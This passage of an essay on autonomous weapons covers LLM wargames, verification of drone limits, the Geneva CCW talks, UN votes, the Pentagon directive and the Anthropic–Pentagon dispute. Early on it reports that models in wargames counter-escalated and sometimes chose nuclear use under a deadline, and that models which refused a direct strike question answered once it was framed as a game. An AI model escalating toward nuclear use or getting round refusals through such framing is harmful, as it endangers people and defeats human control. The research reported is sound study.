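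Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that made the move was told it was a mistake. Something similar happens over the reef, where B sees A's missile but not the misreading that led to it.

Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

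The way researchers present the choice also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models with a game about a fictional resource called "oranium". Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Only one country in the game has nuclear weapons, and using them destroys the opponent and wins at once, so a model that launches may simply be playing to win.

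These experiments can show that a particular model tends to escalate under particular conditions, and whether a deadline or different wording changes that, but not how likely a war is. A real leader who launches nuclear weapons may die in the retaliation, whereas a model can only lose a game. A military would also choose its own instructions for a model and could leave out the most dangerous options.

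The results are even weaker evidence about the jets over the reef. A patrol's software would probably combine a vision model, radar data and fixed rules, without the long written reasoning of Payne's models. Language models are more likely to matter later, when commanders who have just lost eight jets between them ask for advice. If both staffs use models that rarely recommend backing down, the advice could worsen the crisis.

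### The case that machines help restraint

A pilot who believes a missile is coming may shoot to save his own life, but a machine doesn't have a life to protect and doesn't get tired or angry. Altmann and Sauer, who want to ban autonomous weapons, acknowledge that supporters of the weapons make this argument. A country could order its machines to retreat and record the encounter, and could let them be shot down while people work out what has happened.

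Such an order sets *k* to zero in the earlier calculation. The product *kl* is then zero whatever rules the other side uses, so one country can stop the spiral by itself. If A's four jets cost $3 million each, A can lose at most $12 million in the encounter. Giving a crewed patrol the same order would mean asking its pilots to accept being killed.

A wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution led to similar advice. The scenario was a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030, with large uncrewed forces on both sides and an American carrier group supporting the Philippines. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its machines even if China refuses to do the same or agrees and then breaks its promise. Such rules wouldn't stop Chinese machines from causing an accident, but they would make one less likely. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who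 convened the game, told Breaking Defense that adopting them would concede little, because the United States would probably program its machines that way anyway.

Militaries also have selfish reasons for caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz argues that they want their systems to work and that leaders want to keep control over escalation. He writes that many warnings assume states will act against these obvious interests. Faster software could even give a leader an extra minute to think by recognising an attack a minute sooner.

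Restraint becomes riskier as the machines become more important. A country can absorb the loss of four jets over a reef, but one whose whole defence depends on 1,000 drones could lose the war if it waited for the first blow, so it would have a strong reason to let them fire early. A patrol that never shoots back may also invite more attacks, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargame. Rules requiring restraint also offer protection only if the software follows them.

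Whether autonomous forces calm or inflame a crisis depends largely on the orders people give them in advance. Restrictive orders are easiest to keep in place for a small patrol in peacetime, when an accidental war would also be most senseless.

### From a drone clash to a nuclear war

Several steps separate the loss of eight uncrewed jets from nuclear war. The government that lost them would first have to treat the loss as an attack that requires a response, which is less likely when no crew has died. Its response would then have to kill people, perhaps on a ship or at a drone base. The other side would have to retaliate against targets on its rival's territory, such as airfields, radars and command posts. Nuclear forces would be likely to come under threat only after these steps.

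People can stop the process at each of these points. If the chance of escalating past each one were one in five, only one clash in 125 would pass all three. In a tense crisis all three chances would rise together, so the real share could be much higher. Machine speed matters most in the first clash, because the later steps usually take hours or days unless governments automate them too.

Attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could also escalate a crisis. If a radar or command post helps warn of missile attacks, destroying it to win a drone battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Swarms might also threaten nuclear weapons directly, for instance by tracking the trucks that carry missiles.

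Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough. The attacker would have to follow every truck at the same time and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. If the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 trucks, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be less than 8 per cent. Missile submarines are even harder to follow, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly.

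A frightened government might still not trust those odds, and could decide to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack or give local commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks fear of losing a very fast conventional war could push states towards such measures. He also points out that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat would not necessarily break deterrence.

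A false alarm could be enough to escalate a crisis. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated an American missile attack, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A trained model doing the warning system's job would have learned from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. An officer who trusted the model too much might report a false alarm as a real attack.

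Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. On that view, using a swarm is most dangerous against a country with a small or vulnerable arsenal, because that country has the most reason to fear losing its weapons and the least time to check whether an attack is real.

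## What could limit the race

### Why a drone is harder to verify than a missile

Arms-control inspectors can count long-range missiles because the missiles are large, their silos or launch vehicles show up on satellite images, and other countries can track their test flights. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases and check how many warheads a particular missile carried, and neither country could double its arsenal between visits.

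Inspecting a drone's hardware may not reveal whether it is autonomous, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera, computer and radio, and differ only in their software. Even if the owner lets an inspector read the software, a technician can install another version the next day. If that takes one minute per drone, 100 technicians could convert 100,000 drones in about 17 hours. A factory that makes 10,000 drones a month would need ten months to double that fleet.

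Checking more drones doesn't help if the owner removes forbidden software before the inspectors visit. A random check of 300 drones would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with the software if one drone in 100 still carried it during the visit.

Anews points out that even after an attack, public information does not always show how much people were involved. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. An army would record what the operator saw and ordered, then give an international body a short digital fingerprint of the record. The army could keep the record secret unless another country challenged the attack. It would then have to produce the record, and an altered one would not match the fingerprint. But the fingerprint cannot prove that the record was accurate to begin with, or that the operator had time to think.

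### Limits that inspectors could check

Some limits on robots do not depend on knowing what software they will run tomorrow.

| Limit | How other countries could check it | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Count large aircraft at bases and inspect declared factories | Build small drones in workshops or convert civilian ones |
| Range | Track test flights and measure engines and fuel tanks | Launch from a ship or truck nearer the target |
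| Class of target | Examine wrecks and footage of attacks | Change the software after an inspection |
| Test records | Read the records and watch a repeat of the test | Present a different version of the software |

A cap on numbers could work for uncrewed jets like the Fury, which need bases and cost millions of dollars each, but it would be almost useless for FPV drones, which volunteers can assemble in a garage.

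Range limits have a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond the permitted range. American intelligence had detected the tests, but Russia kept the missile despite years of complaints.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can predict. A captured drone could provide some evidence of a violation, because its vision model has a list of the objects it can label. A "person" label would not prove that the drone targeted people, because the public version of YOLOv5 recognises people as well as trucks, and a drone could use the label to avoid people. Investigators would also need footage of what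 the drones attacked.

Test records could show whether a weapon was ever tested in realistic conditions. Governments will be reluctant to share them, because an enemy can learn how to defeat a weapon from records of when it fails.

### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Even if each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28 per cent.

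A group of government experts nevertheless agreed on a report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow this definition. In an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair presents the final report, which includes a definition and calls for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

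Reaching consensus weakened the report considerably. Brazil complained at the same meeting that the report no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable or for their use to be traceable, although every earlier version had. The language on prohibitions was also weaker. Dropping traceability matters for verification, because including it would have encouraged armies to keep records of how a machine came to attack something.

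In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed. On the last night, supporters repeatedly weakened the proposal to win over Russia and the United States, and by 2 a.m. it no longer promised a binding text. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both phrases were gone.

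The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group can recommend making the instrument binding. The article quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) describes the same night as a failure.

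The previous mandate, quoted in CCW (2025), asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", so drafting the instrument itself is a step forward. But the countries that blocked binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

### General Assembly votes and the positions behind them

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly. The 2023 count below comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported the next two committee votes in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly's vote is in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*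 (2025), and the latest figures are from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

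Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly asked for a report, while the latest calls for negotiations. The United States voted for the first but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting against the latest. Voting for negotiations in New York commits a state to less than pressing for a treaty in Geneva, where about 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

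Russia told the September meeting that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States welcomed the new definition but wanted experts to spend several more years studying how existing law applies, and countries to share their practices voluntarily. In October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, Excélsior reports.

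China supports developing rules by consensus and says it would accept a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", but it abstained in the October vote. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this position calculated ambiguity. It lets China appear more cooperative than the United States without accepting any limit on its drones.

Ukraine was not one of the five states that voted against the October resolution, or one of the seven that led the push for a treaty in Geneva. It has military reasons both to oppose a treaty and to support one. Autonomous drones would help it cope with jamming and a shortage of soldiers, but Russia, which has more people and factories, could use the same technology against it.

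Supporters of a treaty could go around the veto. In the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, Panama suggests exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties could call a negotiating conference. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 of the 128 parties, just over half, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate, though some of them may not want to bypass consensus. Countries could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997. Singapore warned in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would hardly limit the competition between those states, but it could make it harder for them to find buyers, and it would bind its members.

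### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

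Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an emergency. A weapon needs a new review if its software or intended targets change substantially. This addresses the problem of updates within one army, but not between rivals. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not choose new targets by itself.

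The 2023 directive is no longer a firm guide, because the presidential order of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update it by September. Congress must be told of any change within 30 days, but it does not have to approve it. The directive can stop a careless programme, but a government that has decided to go faster can rewrite it. Reviews also depend on thorough tests, and the Pentagon has cut its testing staff sharply.

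### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies the software could set limits that a government cannot rewrite by itself. Anthropic tried this in early 2026. Its Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

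Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said current AI models were too unreliable for them. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

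The dispute was therefore more about who would have the final say than about a planned weapon. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers it suspects of serving a foreign adversary. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

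OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on the government's rules, so it adds little protection where those rules permit autonomy.

The dispute shows that a supplier can make it difficult for a government to ignore its limits, since the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. But one company's refusal does not keep a capability from an army that can turn to a competitor or an open-weight model. A refusal would matter even less for small drones, because an army can afford to train its own vision models for them. Supplier limits would be stronger if all the leading companies adopted the same ones, but the Pentagon's reaction gives each company a reason not to be the first.

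### Human presence and disclosure

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring people to be present where autonomous weapons fight, which would restore some of the political deterrent to attacking. In the earlier bargaining example, the rule would cut the chance of war from 44 to 25 per cent when only the attacker has robots. If both sides have them and both obey the rule, the chance stays at 25 per cent, so the rule would mainly protect weak states from strong ones.

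A rule requiring soldiers to accompany robots would be easier to check than a rule about the robots' software, because an enemy that meets no soldiers for weeks will notice. But the rule would have to say how near the soldiers must be. A loose rule would allow a crew to stay ten kilometres behind the robots, at much less risk than infantry beside them. A strict rule would force a country defending itself to expose soldiers whom robots could have kept safe. Ukraine would have little reason to accept that while Russia is attacking it.

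Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to be more open about their autonomous weapons, so that voters and legislators can judge how the weapons are used. A government could publish how often its machines attack without approval and how many people they kill, without revealing how they recognise targets. This would help most in countries where a free press and opposition parties can check the figures, but it would not reassure a rival government that expects the figures to be false.

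### An agreement on incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Before the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. Without having to give up any ships, the two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. Their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

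A similar agreement could give people time to step in when two uncrewed patrols meet over a disputed reef. In the earlier example, the jets met 40 seconds after detecting each other. If the rules kept them 150 kilometres apart, an officer would have five minutes to react to a jet that broke the limit. Both countries want to be over the reef, so they might have to patrol it at different times. They could also ban sharp turns towards another patrol at close range, since a turn like that set off the imagined clash.

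Both sides could check these rules by radar without seeing each other's software. The rules also serve both sides' interests, because neither gains from a fight its leaders did not order. An incident agreement is therefore more realistic than a ban on autonomy.

The record with crewed aircraft is less encouraging. China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China blamed American surveillance flights. Such agreements can prevent accidents, but they don't prevent deliberate harassment, and pilots sometimes fly dangerously because their government wants to drive the other side away. A government could give a robot the same orders with less fear of losing someone.

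### The US-China channel

After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

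A channel between governments works after something has gone wrong. It could not stop the first missile over the reef, but before either side sent more aircraft, it could let one government tell the other that its software had made a mistake. This would help only if the other government believed it, and a government would say the same thing after a deliberate attack. The claim would be more convincing if the caller withdrew its remaining jets at once or shared its flight records.

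A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents may connect technology officials, who might be suited to discussing a runaway software agent but have no authority over a drone patrol. To be useful in a military crisis, it would need officers at both ends who can order machines to hold fire, and both sides would have to practise using it regularly in peacetime.

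### Whether restraint favours whoever cheats

Critics of arms control argue that honest states will keep their promises while others secretly break them. If one army waits for human approval and its enemy does not, the enemy shoots first. Several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia had never joined, so by staying in the treaty those countries were giving up a useful defence that their most likely attacker had kept.

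Restraint can still pay if others would discover cheating soon enough. Suppose two states gain 3 a year each from mutual restraint and 1 each from an open race, while a secret cheater gains 5 until its rival finds out and the race begins. If a state counts each year as worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, and detection takes *n* years, restraint is better for it when

*δ*ⁿ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

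With *δ* at 0.9, cheating leaves a state worse off if its rival would notice within about six and a half years. If cheating is worth 10 a year instead of 5, the limit falls to about two years and five months. Verification therefore does not have to be perfect, but it has to be faster when cheating brings a bigger advantage. A rival might well discover a hidden drone factory within two years. But if a secret software update let the cheater win a war in a week, the rival would find out too late, and no later punishment would make up for the defeat.

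Some restraint is worthwhile even if the other side cheats. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, but the United States did not need biological weapons to deter an attack because it had nuclear ones. A country could similarly give up autonomous attacks on people while keeping automated defences against drones and missiles. That promise would do the most harm to a country facing advancing enemy infantry while jamming regularly cut its drone pilots' links to their aircraft, as in Ukraine.
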